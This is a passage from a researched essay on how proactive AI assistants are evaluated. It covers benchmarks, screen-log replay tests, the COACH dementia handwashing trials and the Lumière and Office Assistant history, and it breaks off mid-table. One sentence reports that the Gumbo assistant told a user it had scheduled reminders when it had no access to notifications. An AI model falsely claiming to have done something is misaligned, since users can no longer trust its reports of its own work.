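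Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of nine language models with three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. Claude Opus 5 did best at finding and doing useful work, scoring 65.1 out of 100. It correctly put urgent work first and postponed the rest in 51.7% of cases, while every other model did so in less than 20%. It matched the user's preferred degree of independence 52.4% of the time, compared with 39% to 51% for the others. Scores for useful work correlated only weakly with scores for timing (0.31) and for respecting the user's preference (0.34). Raising the reasoning effort of GPT 5.6-Sol from none to the highest level increased its score for useful work from 50.0 to 58.9, but its scores for timing and for respecting the user's preference levelled off.

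For one of those trust scores, language models judged how much the user would trust the assistant. They gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for competence, even though it often did either more or less than the user wanted. To find out what people think, Oh and colleagues showed 30 students and professionals written scenarios, mostly adapted from the benchmark. In one, a user has asked the assistant to get confirmation before adding anything to the calendar. On some days it asks first, and on others it adds a study session at a suitable time and tells the user afterwards. Participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the assistant went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, and rose by only 1.27 points when it went back to respecting them.

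Participants were also much more willing to accept help at a convenient time. They accepted correct help that competed with their current work 26.7% of the time, but accepted help that the assistant prepared overnight 97.8% of the time, even though they would have to correct it in the morning. The burden of an offer therefore depends on its timing as well as its correctness, and a single fixed penalty for wrong offers does not account for timing.

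These answers support the benchmark's decision to score timing and independence separately from useful work. They also suggest that language models are too lenient as judges of trust, though the models rated the assistants' actual runs and the people rated written examples. The participants already knew language models and agents well, and they were imagining someone else's week. The study didn't test the assumption that the simulated users behave like people. Both benchmarks rely on invented events, whereas ProAgentBench uses records of what people did on their computers.

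## Tests on records of real computer use

Unlike the simulated airline customers and phone users, people recorded during their working day have goals that no researcher invented. In a replay test, researchers log what people do on their computers, show an assistant the log up to some moment, and compare its guess with what the person did next.

Replay is easy to repeat, and every method faces exactly the same requests, so a higher score can't come from having easier users. But the log stays the same whatever the assistant offers, so replay can't measure whether people would accept the help, get annoyed by it or change their plans because of it.

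### From doors to folders

Fern and colleagues, who proved the bound on wrong offers, also ran three experiments that applied one framework to toy domains and to a desktop tool. Few researchers have done this. The toy domains were two games, which twelve graduate students in computer science played. In the door game, a player crosses a grid of 49 squares to fetch something such as wood, food or gold. Every square has four doors, and an open door closes after one step. After each of the player's actions, the assistant can open a door, and there is no penalty for opening the wrong one.

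In the kitchen game, the player cooks one of eight dishes with ingredients from two shelves. The assistant can fetch, mix and heat ingredients but not pour them into the bowl, because pouring is irreversible. If the assistant fetches the wrong ingredient, the player has to put it back.

| Assistant | Door game: actions saved | Kitchen game: actions saved |
|---|---|---|
| Opens doors at random | 25% | – |
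| Infers the goal | 51% | 54% |
| Infers the goal and simulates the player's next moves | 55% | 64% |
| Knows the goal | 78% | – |

Even an assistant that knows the goal can't save every action in the door game, because the player always opens the first door. An assistant that inferred the goal closed about half the gap between one that helped at random and one that knew the goal.

In a 2006 report on the two games, Fern and colleagues say they assigned the goals because people in earlier, informal tests had changed their own goals halfway through, so the savings apply only to people whose goals stay fixed. The researchers also had no recordings of people playing without help, so they compared each game with the best possible unassisted play. Real players make mistakes, so the assistant may have saved them more than the table shows. An earlier version of the kitchen with seven recipes saved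 only about 40%, partly because most of the recipes shared ingredients. The percentages therefore depend on the game as well as the method.

The desktop experiment tested ways to help users find the right folder when opening or saving a file. The existing folder predictor, by Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich, suggested three folders and opened the first one automatically. The user needed no clicks if the first folder was right, and one click if the second or third was. Fern and colleagues replayed 810 logged requests over 226 folders and tried two changes to the predictor. The first was to revise the suggestions after every click. The second was to consider all the folders, instead of only those the user had opened before and the folders above them.

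| Folders considered | Clicks with one set of suggestions | Clicks with revised suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Previously used folders and those above them | 1.37 (existing tool) | 1.34 |
| All 226 folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Both changes together reduced the average number of clicks by about 10%. This isn't directly comparable with the 51% to 64% saved in the games, where Fern and colleagues compared their assistant with no help. On the desktop, they compared it with a tool that already worked well. They cite an average of 2.6 clicks with the Windows default. The assistant's average of 1.23 is 53% lower, about the same saving as in the door game. This comparison is rough because the Windows figure comes from the earlier evaluation of the existing tool, but it shows how much the baseline matters.

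The folder test also had no live users. A program stood in for them, accepting every suggestion that shortened the path and otherwise taking the best route. Some of the students in the door game, by contrast, followed the same path whichever doors the assistant opened. With the version of the assistant that simulated their next moves, the savings for individual players ranged from 46% to 63%. A real user saving a new file may not have decided yet where to put it, so a suggestion could change the destination, but the log contains only the destination the person chose at the time.

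The uniform distribution that Fern and colleagues mixed into the existing tool's probabilities let their assistant suggest folders the user had never opened:

$$P(f) = \mu\, P_{\text{old}}(f) + (1-\mu)\,\frac{1}{226}$$

Here $\mu$ is the share of requests so far that went to a folder the user had used before. It is low early in a task, when many folders are new, and rises as the user returns to familiar ones. With $\mu = 0.9$, a folder with zero probability under the existing tool gets 0.04% under the mixture, which is too low for it to be suggested at first. But if the user ignores the suggestions and clicks into a part of the tree with five folders, all new, the mixture gives each one 20%, while the existing tool still gives each one zero. Three suggestions from the mixture then have a 60% chance of including the right folder. This may explain why the two changes saved 0.14 clicks together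 but only 0.03 and 0.05 separately.

### Moments when people turned to a chatbot

Scoring the folder test requires no judgement, because the computer logs where each file was. Most needs aren't logged like this, so researchers have to decide when a person needed help and what kind.

For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers' computers for a month, taking one screenshot per second. Most of the volunteers were undergraduate or master's students, in fields that included computer science, finance, biomedicine and translation. They could delete any screenshot they didn't want to share. The final data set covers more than 500 hours and contains 28,528 events, each a stretch of activity in one application window.

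A language model that can read images used up to six screenshots from each event, along with the text on screen, to detect whether the person was using a chatbot or a similar tool. It found 7,222 such events, about a quarter of the total. The benchmark treats these as the moments when people needed help. An assistant is given the preceding five minutes and must predict whether the person needs help now and what they will ask for. For comparison, Tang and colleagues picked similar-looking moments when the person didn't turn to a chatbot.

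The table shows how language models did without training for the task. The last row is calculated for a hypothetical assistant that always offers to look up information. The calculation assumes that half of the test moments were real requests, as the models' scores imply, and that the mix of requests was the same as in the full data set.

| Assistant | Timing correct | Real requests detected | F1 score for timing | Kind of help correct |
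|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4% | 81.1% | 0.70 | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 93.4% | 0.70 | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% | 96.2% | 0.68 | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 53.0% | 97.0% | 0.67 | 37.1% |
| Always offers to look up information | 50% | 100% | 0.67 | 35% |

An F1 score of 0.70 is only slightly better than an assistant would get by ignoring the screen. Most of the models detected almost every request because they offered help almost all the time. Newer models may do better. Giving the models a structured summary of each user's past habits raised their average accuracy on timing from 53.7% to 60.1%.

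The even split between moments with and without a request also makes the task look more like real use than it is. DeepSeek-V3.2 offered help at about 52% of the moments when the person didn't turn to a chatbot. If people needed help at only one moment in ten and this rate stayed the same, only about 15% of its offers would be wanted. The offers would then be worthwhile only if the harm from an unwanted one was less than about a sixth of the benefit from a wanted one. The true share of wanted offers would probably be higher, because Tang and colleagues chose moments that were hard to tell apart.

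### Real requests come in bursts

Tang and colleagues also tested whether a language model would ask for help at the same times as people. They gave it the moments at which a request was possible and let it decide whether to make one. They then measured how unevenly the requests were spread:

$$B = \frac{\sigma - m}{\sigma + m}$$

Here $m$ is the average gap between requests and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. If requests arrive at random at a constant rate, $B$ is zero, and it approaches 1 as they become more clustered. It was 0.787 for people and 0.166 for the language model, so the standard deviation was about 8.4 times the average gap for people and 1.4 times for the model. People asked several questions in quick succession and then none for a long time. An assistant that learned from the model's requests would probably offer too much help in the quiet periods and too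 little just after a question.

The difference between real and synthetic data also affected training. Tang and colleagues trained two small language models on either 741 real examples or the same number of synthetic ones, generated with a method from earlier research. They tested both versions on the real records.

| Model and training data | Timing correct | Kind of help correct |
|---|---|---|
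| Llama 3.1 8B, no training | 57.3% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, synthetic data | 62.1% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real data | 74.0% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, no training | 51.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, synthetic data | 54.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, real data | 63.5% | 41.8% |

Real data improved timing accuracy about three to four times as much as synthetic data did. However, the real training examples came from the same pool of volunteers as the test, so some of the advantage may come from familiarity with their habits and software. The comparison also used only one way of generating synthetic data. Even so, the result is a reason to report scores on real and synthetic data separately, including in benchmarks such as *Act2Intention* (2026), which combines collected and automatically generated data to cover 72,511 intentions across 52 phone apps.

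Even with real records, the benchmark defines need narrowly, as using a chatbot. A student who struggles with a spreadsheet for an hour without thinking of a chatbot counts as not needing help, so an assistant that correctly offers help during that hour loses points. A student who does open a chatbot may prefer to ask in their own words and not want an offer. The benchmark therefore measures how well an assistant predicts chatbot use, which is related to, but different from, predicting when people would welcome help.

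### Predicting a month of phone use

Researchers can avoid deciding when people needed help by predicting everything they do. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, used 1.9 million screenshots from the phones of 20 people, taken over four weeks in 2021. A language model turned them into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The researchers then trained a predictor, LongNAP, separately for each person. It works as follows:

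1. It looks at the person's last 16 actions and writes a short guess about what they are doing.
2. It uses this guess to search its notes on the person's earlier behaviour.
3. It revises the guess using the notes it finds and predicts the next eight actions.
4. In training, another language model compares the prediction with what the person did and gives a score from 0 to 1. LongNAP learns to get higher scores and saves its best reasoning as new notes.

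The researchers trained LongNAP on the first two weeks of each person's record and tested it on the fourth week. Its average score was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for Gemini 3.0 Flash, a larger model that was given examples from the person's past but wasn't trained on their record. A score of 0.5 roughly means that the prediction has the right activities but misses some details or steps. LongNAP reached that level in 17.1% of all cases, and in 25.9% of the tenth of cases where its confidence was highest.

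LongNAP predicted some people much better than others. One of the two highest scores, 0.46, was for someone who used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. Scores were also much higher when the model was trained on the person's own records. Versions trained this way for five people averaged about 0.38, while a version trained on ten other people averaged about 0.26 on the same five.

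These scores depend on language models at two points. The model that scored the tests had also provided the training reward, so LongNAP may have learned to make predictions that this particular model scores highly. But when two of the researchers compared predictions themselves, they also preferred LongNAP's to those of the other methods. Language models also produced the descriptions of people's actions that the predictions are scored against, and these descriptions contain errors. In a check on three recorded computer sessions, descriptions made from screenshots alone scored 0.60 against descriptions written by people.

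A more basic problem is that people don't always do what they want. In one of the paper's examples, someone has snoozed their alarm three times, and the predicted next action is to snooze it again. That prediction may well be correct, but an assistant that snoozed the alarm for them could make them late for work. Shaikh and colleagues make the same point about people who procrastinate. If a test only rewards predicting behaviour, an assistant can do well without distinguishing the behaviour from the person's goal, which SIPS had to do in the gem puzzle.

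### Asking people whether the guess was right

The same actions on a screen can also fit several goals. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) gives the example of a person who might choose a flight for its price or its departure time. The log shows the same taps either way, so only the person can say which reason is right.

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge a program's inferences about them. The program reads emails or screenshots and writes statements about the user, for example that they probably travel often. It gives each statement a confidence score and revises statements as new evidence comes in. Eighteen people ran it on their last 200 emails and judged a sample of the results. They rated 76% of the statements correct, including all those with the highest confidence.

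A program can easily be accurate if its statements are obvious, though. Two simpler versions, without some of the steps for finding and revising earlier statements, were about as accurate, at 73% and 74%. When people compared statements directly, the full version won 62% of its comparisons, while the simpler ones won 46% and 42%. The program made some mistakes because it treated whatever appeared in the inbox as evidence about its owner. For one participant, it confidently inferred an interest from a phishing email.

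Five people then used Gumbo, an assistant built on this program, for five days. It watched their screens for the first day before it began making suggestions. The participants judged 79% of its statements about them correct, but rated only 25% of its suggestions as strong or excellent. Another 21% were promising but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. For example, it told one user that it had scheduled reminders, although it had no access to notifications. Some suggestions also came when the person was already finishing the task or had finished it.

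Gumbo's confidence scores were also less informative than its accuracy suggests. Shaikh and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Gumbo scored 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement a probability of 50%. The errors came mostly from too little confidence. That is safer than too much if the assistant acts on its guesses, but it would still make the assistant stay silent or ask unnecessary questions when it had the right idea. Gumbo scored better in the email study, at 0.17, but giving every statement a probability of 76% would have scored 0.18.

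The participants were the researchers' acquaintances or friends of those acquaintances, and one said they would never have installed the program without knowing and trusting the researcher. Shaikh and colleagues expect the results to apply mainly to technical users who are familiar with AI.

### What happens after the offer

The Gumbo study also produced reactions that a replay test would have missed. One participant had been putting off a podcast that their adviser had recommended. They called the connections Gumbo suggested between the podcast and their research "total garbage", but the suggestion got them to listen to the podcast, and they worked on the topic for hours afterward. A replay test would have counted the suggestion as a failure. Another participant had never worked out how to turn on email notifications and was delighted when Gumbo provided a guide. If they had never asked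 a chatbot about it, a benchmark like ProAgentBench would not have recorded that they needed help.

A log also can't show what a person would have done after accepting help. Suppose a person spent twenty minutes looking for a spreadsheet formula, and in the replay the assistant offers the right one after the first minute. A live user could take it and move on. In the log, the person keeps searching, so the replay test still scores the assistant on nineteen minutes of work that the help would have made unnecessary. The test also can't measure how much a wrong offer would have distracted the person. Tang and colleagues leave tests with live users to future work.

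In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant called Coco with ten people, who used it for a week during their normal computer work. Coco watched the screen, decided when to offer help, and adjusted its instructions according to how the user responded. The researchers counted a thumbs-up as a correct offer, a thumbs-down or dismissing the offer unread as a false alarm, and a request for help while Coco was silent as a missed need. On the first day, six of the ten received no suggestion they rated as helpful. Over the week, the average F1 score rose from 0.20 to 0.52.

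The same language model had improved by a similar amount, from 0.19 to 0.48, on a benchmark in which another model played four kinds of user. The similar gains are an encouraging sign of transfer, but the two tests define need differently. The simulated users' needs came from written descriptions of their preferences, while a live user's need counted as missed only if the user asked for help. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this rule probably leaves out some missed needs, which would make the live score too high.

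One of the researchers also examined what Coco had learned from a week on their own computer. By the second day, it treated a visible "TODO" in a document as a sign that help was welcome. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a TODO but not when they were only scrolling through the document. By the seventh, it had also learned that the researcher welcomed help writing missing text but preferred to insert checked material themselves.

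A log recorded without an assistant contains no reactions to one, so it can't be used to learn such distinctions. But the live study can't show how much of the improvement came from Coco's learning, because all ten participants used the adaptive version. Some of them may have learned over the week what Coco was good at and when to ask it for help.

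## Field trials and released products

Gumbo and Coco each ran for about a week with a few volunteers. Two older assistants came closer to everyday use. COACH guided people with dementia through washing their hands, first in a care home and later in a washroom where nobody supervised it. Lumière, a Microsoft research project, inferred what Excel users needed help with. Microsoft released parts of it in 1997 in the Office Assistant, the cartoon paperclip known as Clippy. Both projects used the same approach that Fern and colleagues applied to folders, in which a program estimates what it can't see and then weighs the benefit of helping against the burden.

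### How COACH chose when to speak

COACH never had to infer a goal. Its designers assumed that the person at the sink should end up with clean, dry hands and the tap off. The uncertainty was about how far the person had got and whether they could carry on without help. Hoey, Poupart and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video*, describe how the system works:

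1. A camera above the sink follows both hands and the towel, and reports whether each is at the tap, the soap, the water or elsewhere.
2. The program updates its probabilities for the state of the task (whether the hands are dirty, soapy or clean, whether they are wet, and whether the water is running) and for what the person is doing. It also estimates three things about the person: how severe their dementia is, whether they are aware of what they are doing, and what kind of prompt they respond to. All the combinations together make 207,360 hidden states.
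3. It updates only when a movement would change these probabilities substantially, or when the person has done nothing new for a long time.
4. It looks up the best of 25 actions in a plan calculated beforehand. It can wait, play a prompt or call a caregiver. Prompts range from a short spoken reminder to a video demonstration.

The plan receives a large reward when the person finishes and a penalty for each prompt. The penalty is higher for detailed prompts and for people who know what they are doing, because unnecessary instructions make people feel less independent. Calling the caregiver carries a large penalty if the person could have responded to a prompt. The researchers set all these numbers by hand, and a computer then took 42 hours to work out the plan.

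They first tested the plan on simulated people who behaved exactly as the model assumed. It averaged 4.8, compared with 0.5 for a program that did nothing and 7.9 for one that could see the hidden state. But a simple set of hand-written thresholds averaged 4.6, not significantly less than the plan. As in the gridworld puzzles of Shen and colleagues, a much simpler helper gave most of the benefit.

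### Six people at a sink

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial of the system in a Toronto care home. Six of the eight people recruited completed the trial, five with moderate dementia and one with severe. Each person washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. For the first two weeks, a caregiver hired for the study helped as she normally would. For the next two weeks, she left the person with COACH and watched from the hallway, coming in only if COACH called her or she saw a need. The researchers then repeated both phases.

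The table shows averages per session. The researchers counted a step as done alone if no human helped, even if COACH had prompted the person.

| Participant | Steps done alone (of 5), without COACH | With COACH | Caregiver contacts, without COACH | With COACH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (severe dementia) | 0.38 | 1.33 | 15.19 | 15.56 |
| S3 | 4.95 | 5.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| S4 | 4.10 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
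| S5 | 3.60 | 4.53 | 4.10 | 1.33 |
| S6 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| S8 | 4.57 | 5.00 | 2.05 | 1.94 |

Mihailidis and colleagues report that the five people with moderate dementia did 11% more steps alone. They give the fall in caregiver contacts as 60% in one place and 66% in another, while the averages in their table give 61%. S4 and S5 account for 93% of that fall. S3 and S6 hardly needed help to begin with, so they had little room to improve. The researchers also credit S8 with doing every step alone, which is hard to reconcile with the approximately two caregiver contacts she still needed per session.

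Performance dropped when the researchers took COACH away and recovered when they brought it back, so the participants had not simply learned the routine. But the caregiver, who was there to step in during the phases without COACH, waited in the hallway when it was in use. The researchers never had her wait outside with COACH off, so the trial can't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of leaving people alone for longer.

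The researchers' counts suggest that the time COACH gave people to act may have helped them as much as its prompts did. Over about 20 sessions each with COACH, the five people with moderate dementia did roughly 46 more steps alone than they did without it, but they completed a step in response to a correct prompt only 25 times. Mihailidis and colleagues noticed that people sometimes carried on correctly after stopping for a few seconds, which was longer than most caregivers would wait.

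### Half the prompts were unnecessary

COACH gave 147 prompts when someone needed one and 152 when nobody did, and it missed 18 occasions when it should have spoken. The researchers describe 78% of its actions as correct, but most of those were times it rightly stayed silent. Of the prompts it gave, 49% were needed. By the rule for offers that can do harm, prompting with that accuracy is worthwhile only if an unneeded prompt does no more harm than a needed one does good.

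More than two thirds of the unneeded prompts told people to use the soap, and over half of those came after the person had finished washing, usually while they were drying their hands. To let COACH recover if it wrongly registered the task as finished, the designers had made its estimate drift slowly from "hands clean" back to "hands not washed". As a result, anyone who dried their hands slowly got a prompt to start again. SIPS, the goal-inference program for gridworlds, brings back discarded goals for a similar reason, but its mistakes never interrupted anyone.

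Unneeded prompts irritated and sometimes confused people. S6 would ask what she had done and then tell COACH to "Shut up". S5 often obeyed, went back to an earlier step and lost track, so the caregiver had to help. Missed prompts upset people less but usually left them stuck, which also meant the caregiver had to help. Designers might therefore set the same system differently depending on whether they want to spare the caregiver or avoid annoying the person.

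### From the simulation to the care home

Few projects have scored the same plan in simulation and with real users. Hoey and colleagues did so by having a person watch the videos and record what each participant was really doing. Based on that record, the plan scored an average of 3.74 in the trial, 78% of the 4.8 it scored in simulation. They conclude that their model describes the real task fairly well.

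The average depends heavily on one participant, S3, who washed her hands almost perfectly without help and scored 11.77. The other five averaged 2.1, less than half the simulated score. The simulation also covered a different mix of people, so neither ratio measures the loss from simulation to real use exactly. The individual scores, which ranged from 0.51 to 11.77, are better evidence of how much the result depended on the participant.

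One of S8's sessions shows a gap in the model that can't be seen in an average score. S8 turned on the water, rinsed her hands and reached for the towel without using soap. COACH prompted her to use the soap after 31 seconds and played a video after 49, but she ignored both. After about 70 seconds, COACH assigned most of its probability to her being unaware of what she was doing and unresponsive to any prompt, and called the caregiver.

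Across the trial, S8 regularly left out the soap, and Mihailidis and colleagues report that she often answered the prompt with "No thank you, I don't want to". COACH used only video, so it couldn't detect these replies. Its model had no state for a person who understands the prompt and declines, so it could attribute a refusal only to a lack of awareness or responsiveness, much as the assistant in the hallway could attribute a walk past the red door only to a mistake. In a care home there are good reasons to insist on soap, and calling the caregiver may have been right, but an assistant for people with their own goals would make a serious error if it treated refusal as incapacity.

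### COACH without supervision

Czarnuch, Cohen and colleagues (2013) installed COACH in a washroom at the Toronto Memory Program and let it run unsupervised from February to May 2012. Twenty people washed their hands 41 times. COACH was only 46.6% accurate at identifying the steps they completed.

Planning mattered less than the failure to adjust the system to individual users, which Murali Dharan, Alam and Mihailidis (2021) describe in *Speech-based prompting system to assist with activities of daily living*. The system found hands by their colour, so it failed with darker skin, rolled-up sleeves and bald heads. It also failed when people moved out of the area around the soap or took the towel away from its usual place. Before the care-home trial, Hoey and colleagues had checked the tracker on video of two people and found that it lost a hand or the towel in less than 2% of frames. That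 test measured something different, and it did not reveal the problems that would arise with twenty new people.

A rebuilt version later recognised 93.7% of completed steps in another supervised trial. That is a large improvement, but supervision was one of the conditions that differed between the first success and the failure.

Murali Dharan and colleagues replaced the camera with conversation. Their version asks whether the tap is on or the hands are dry, and asks the person to confirm the answer. It identified 97.5% of completed steps. However, the ten people who tested it were healthy adults, and COACH is meant for people with dementia, who may not know which steps they have done. The healthy adults stood in for these users, much as simulated users do in other studies, and were probably easier to help.

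COACH does not appear to have reached routine use. Thirteen years after the care-home trial, the work was still at the feasibility-study stage. Woodbridge, Sullivan and colleagues (2016) systematically reviewed 72 studies on changing the surroundings of people with dementia. In *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*, they report that 85% of the studies took place in residential care and only 15% in private homes. They describe research on assistive technology in this area as in its infancy.

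COACH also remained a system for a single task, as *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* (2024) notes. Mihailidis and colleagues had hoped to add brushing teeth and using the toilet, which would have required the assistant to infer which activity the person had begun. Murali Dharan and colleagues describe an earlier system, PROACT, that tried to do this with electronic tags on household objects. Fourteen people chose activities from a list, and PROACT identified the activities correctly 88% of the time. It had trouble telling handwashing, toileting and brushing teeth apart, because all three begin with walking into the washroom and touching the light switch. An assistant has the most time to help during the first steps of an activity, when several goals look the same.

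### Watching people use Excel

Lumière, which began in 1993, had the opposite problem, because an Excel user might need help with many different things and the program could detect only clicks, keystrokes and the state of the spreadsheet. In *The Lumière Project* (2013, first published in 1998), Horvitz, Breese and colleagues first tested whether people could do the job. Volunteers worked on a set of spreadsheet tasks while Excel experts in another room, who didn't know the tasks, watched their screens and typed advice that appeared to come from an experimental help system.

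The experts could often work out what a volunteer was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes they were confused at first. Bad advice did harm because volunteers read it carefully and took it seriously, and many started to experiment with whatever feature it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed the goal correctly, and gave more advice of the same kind. With practice they became more cautious and learned to begin their advice with "if you are trying to".

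The researchers turned the experts' clues into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors make others more or less likely. The clues included searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, undoing a step, and closing a window straight after opening it. The prototype covered about 40 problems that Excel users might have. It also recorded the tasks each user had completed and the help they had read, since a beginner and an expert who pause in the same place may need different help.

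Lumière gave clues less weight as they aged, because older clues are less informative about what a person needs now. Suppose that one person in five needs help at any given moment, and that 80% of people who need help have just searched through the menus, compared with 20% of people who don't. Seeing a search raises the probability that this person needs help from 20% to 50%. As the person goes on to do other things, the model moves the 80% and 20% towards the values for someone who has not searched, which are 20% and 80%. After one half-life both are 50%, so the search no longer affects the estimate and the probability is back to 20%. The experts set the half-life for each clue, often as a number of user actions.

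Lumière calculated the probability of each problem the user might have and, separately, the probability that the user would want help at that moment. Only the second determined whether the program offered help. If it rose above a threshold, a small window appeared with suggestions. Users could raise or lower the threshold with a slider in the window, which the researchers called a volume control. Someone who finds an unwanted offer four times as bad as a wanted one is good would do best to set the threshold at 80%. If the user ignored the window, it displayed a brief apology and disappeared, and the program made no further offer until its estimate of the likely problems had changed.

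Lumière handles interruptions better than many later assistants in small domains because it lets users say how much interruption they will accept. But Horvitz and colleagues report no figures on how often its inferences were correct or how often people welcomed its offers.

### What Microsoft shipped

The Office Assistant differed from the prototype in almost every part that affected when it could guess and how well. The table is based on the account by Horvitz and colleagues, except for the entry on simple rules, which comes from Horvitz's website.

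| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs it could recognise | About 40 | Up to thousands in each program |
| Actions used as evidence | Patterns over time, such as a search followed by a pause | A few simple, recent actions |
| The user's skill | Tracked from one session to the next | Not considered |
| Typed questions | Combined with recent actions | Interpreted without them |
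| When it offered help uninvited | When the probability of wanting help passed the user's threshold | When a simple rule applied |

The Bayesian part of the Office Assistant therefore worked only when the user asked for help. In *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz explains that the Office team added a separate, fairly simple system of rules on top of it to make the character appear with tips. The best-known rule was in Word. If someone started a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the paperclip appeared with a message that they seemed to be writing a letter.

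That guess was probably right most of the time, but a correct guess about the goal did not make the offer useful. Horvitz and colleagues distinguish a goal (the task a person is working on) from a need (information or an action that would save them effort). Most people who have typed "Dear" and a name have already begun the letter without help. Suppose that 95% of them are writing a letter but only 10% want help with it. Offering help is then worthwhile only if an unwanted offer does less than a ninth as much harm as a wanted one does good. An assistant that uses 95% instead of 10% in this calculation will interrupt far too often, even if it infers goals accurately.

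The help itself was also poor. Steven Sinofsky, in *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a memoir of working on Office, recalls that anyone who accepted it got a very complicated series of screens with mostly unused options. Users might have responded differently to better help, even with the same rule behind the offer.

### Two explanations of the same failure

Horvitz and Sinofsky disagree about why the product failed. Horvitz writes that as soon as the researchers heard of the plan, they worried that the rules would distract people, and they hoped later versions would use the Bayesian method to decide when to offer help. On this view, the product failed because it left out the method that would have kept the paperclip from interrupting people.

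Sinofsky thinks the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time", because Office had too many commands, and too many possible decisions at any moment, for the program to be truly helpful. He calls the letter rule the decisive mistake. The researcher behind the Bayesian technology later told *The Economist* that Microsoft hadn't used enough of it. Sinofsky remembers this with some bitterness, because he felt the feature had been as much the researchers' work as the Office team's.

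The evidence favours Horvitz's account of what the product contained. The research paper, written while both groups were still working together, also states that the Office Assistant did not use probability to decide when to offer help. Lumière's threshold never shipped, so the public's irritation with uninvited offers is not evidence for or against it. Nobody compared the full system with the simple rules in daily work, and a program that watched for pauses might have annoyed people in other ways, because a pause can mean that someone is stuck, thinking or answering the phone.

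Accounts of the paperclip usually give too little weight to Sinofsky's point about the number of commands. The prototype covered about 40 problems in one program, while the product had to cover thousands in each of several programs, with less evidence about each user. Those changes would make inference harder even if the method were sound. But Sinofsky gives no measurements, so it is impossible to tell how well the Bayesian part answered the questions people did ask.

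Complaints about the paperclip are also hard to interpret because people who disliked it may have disliked the animation, the timing, the advice or all three. The Office team used the character to deliver routine messages too, such as whether to save a file, and Sinofsky expected from the start that most of the controversy would be about the character and not the help.

Testing before release did not settle how well the Office Assistant would work in real use. Horvitz reports that Microsoft put more than 25,000 hours of usability studies into Office 97 as a whole. According to Sinofsky, people who tested the Assistant were often surprised by it and praised it more often than most people would now believe, while many technical users wanted to turn it off immediately. Microsoft improved the Assistant in the next version of Office and retired it in the one after that. A laboratory session measures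 the first impressions of people who have come to try the software, whereas people at work are trying to finish a task, such as writing a letter.

The Office Assistant's failure is weak evidence that programs can't infer people's goals, since its most hated guess was an easy one that it probably got right. The failure is good evidence about interruptions and about how a method can change on its way into a product.

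### What accepted help and large numbers of users can prove

Companies that make coding assistants can record whether programmers accept each suggestion, but acceptance does not prove that the assistant guessed correctly. In the early Lumière experiment, volunteers followed wrong advice, and the experts who gave it took that as proof that they were right. A program that learned from whether volunteers followed its advice would have made the same mistake and learned to repeat the wrong advice.

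S5's responses to COACH were misleading in the same way. He responded to more of its prompts than anyone else in the trial, whether or not they were correct, and following the wrong ones made the task harder. S8 ignored nearly every prompt to use the soap, although she needed it by the care home's standards. Whether people accept a prompt depends on their habits and their trust in the assistant, as well as on whether the assistant correctly inferred what they needed.

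Rejections are ambiguous too. In Ellis and colleagues' programming study, people accepted fewer suggestions in total from the assistant they preferred. A company that measured success by the number of accepted suggestions would have chosen the assistant people liked less.

The number of people who have an assistant is even weaker evidence of how accurate its inferences are. The Office Assistant came with Microsoft Office, so its reach depended on how many people wanted a word processor and a spreadsheet. COACH's main trial had six users, but the researchers recorded every unneeded prompt and every missed one, so much more is known about its mistakes than about the Office Assistant's.

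## What tests would show that a method works in a product

Acceptance rates and user numbers are poor evidence of how well an assistant infers goals, so a developer needs tests designed for the purpose. The right tests depend on whether the developer claims that a method helps real users or that scores in a small domain predict which methods help real users more.

A developer can show that a method helps by comparing it with good alternatives on enough people. Researchers who want to show that a small domain predicts real use have to score several methods in both settings. Suppose five methods all save office workers time, but the one that saves the most came last in the gridworld. A developer who had relied on the gridworld to choose between them would have passed over the most helpful one.

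### What has to vary

For external validity, Campbell and Stanley ask which populations, settings, treatments and measurements a result generalizes to. For an assistant, the population is its users, and the setting includes the software, the tasks and the consequences of a mistake. The treatment is the assistant as people experience it, including its speed and how it displays offers of help. The measurement is whatever the researcher counts as success. Recruiting a wider range of people varies only the population. A test should also check the treatment, because a product may leave out part of the method, as when Microsoft released a version of Lumière without the threshold that decided when to interrupt.

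A result can also carry over in direction but not in size. That may be enough for a developer choosing between two methods, but one deciding whether a feature is worth its running costs needs to know how much time it saves.

Testers learn most from the variations that seem most likely to make the method fail, such as complete beginners, people who write in a second language, or a task where one wrong action has serious consequences. Helping in all of these cases is stronger evidence that a method works than helping a thousand similar students.

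### Ranking five methods twice

Suppose researchers score five methods in a gridworld and then with office workers. The table shows the ranks, where 1 is best.

| Method | Rank in the gridworld | Rank with office workers | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

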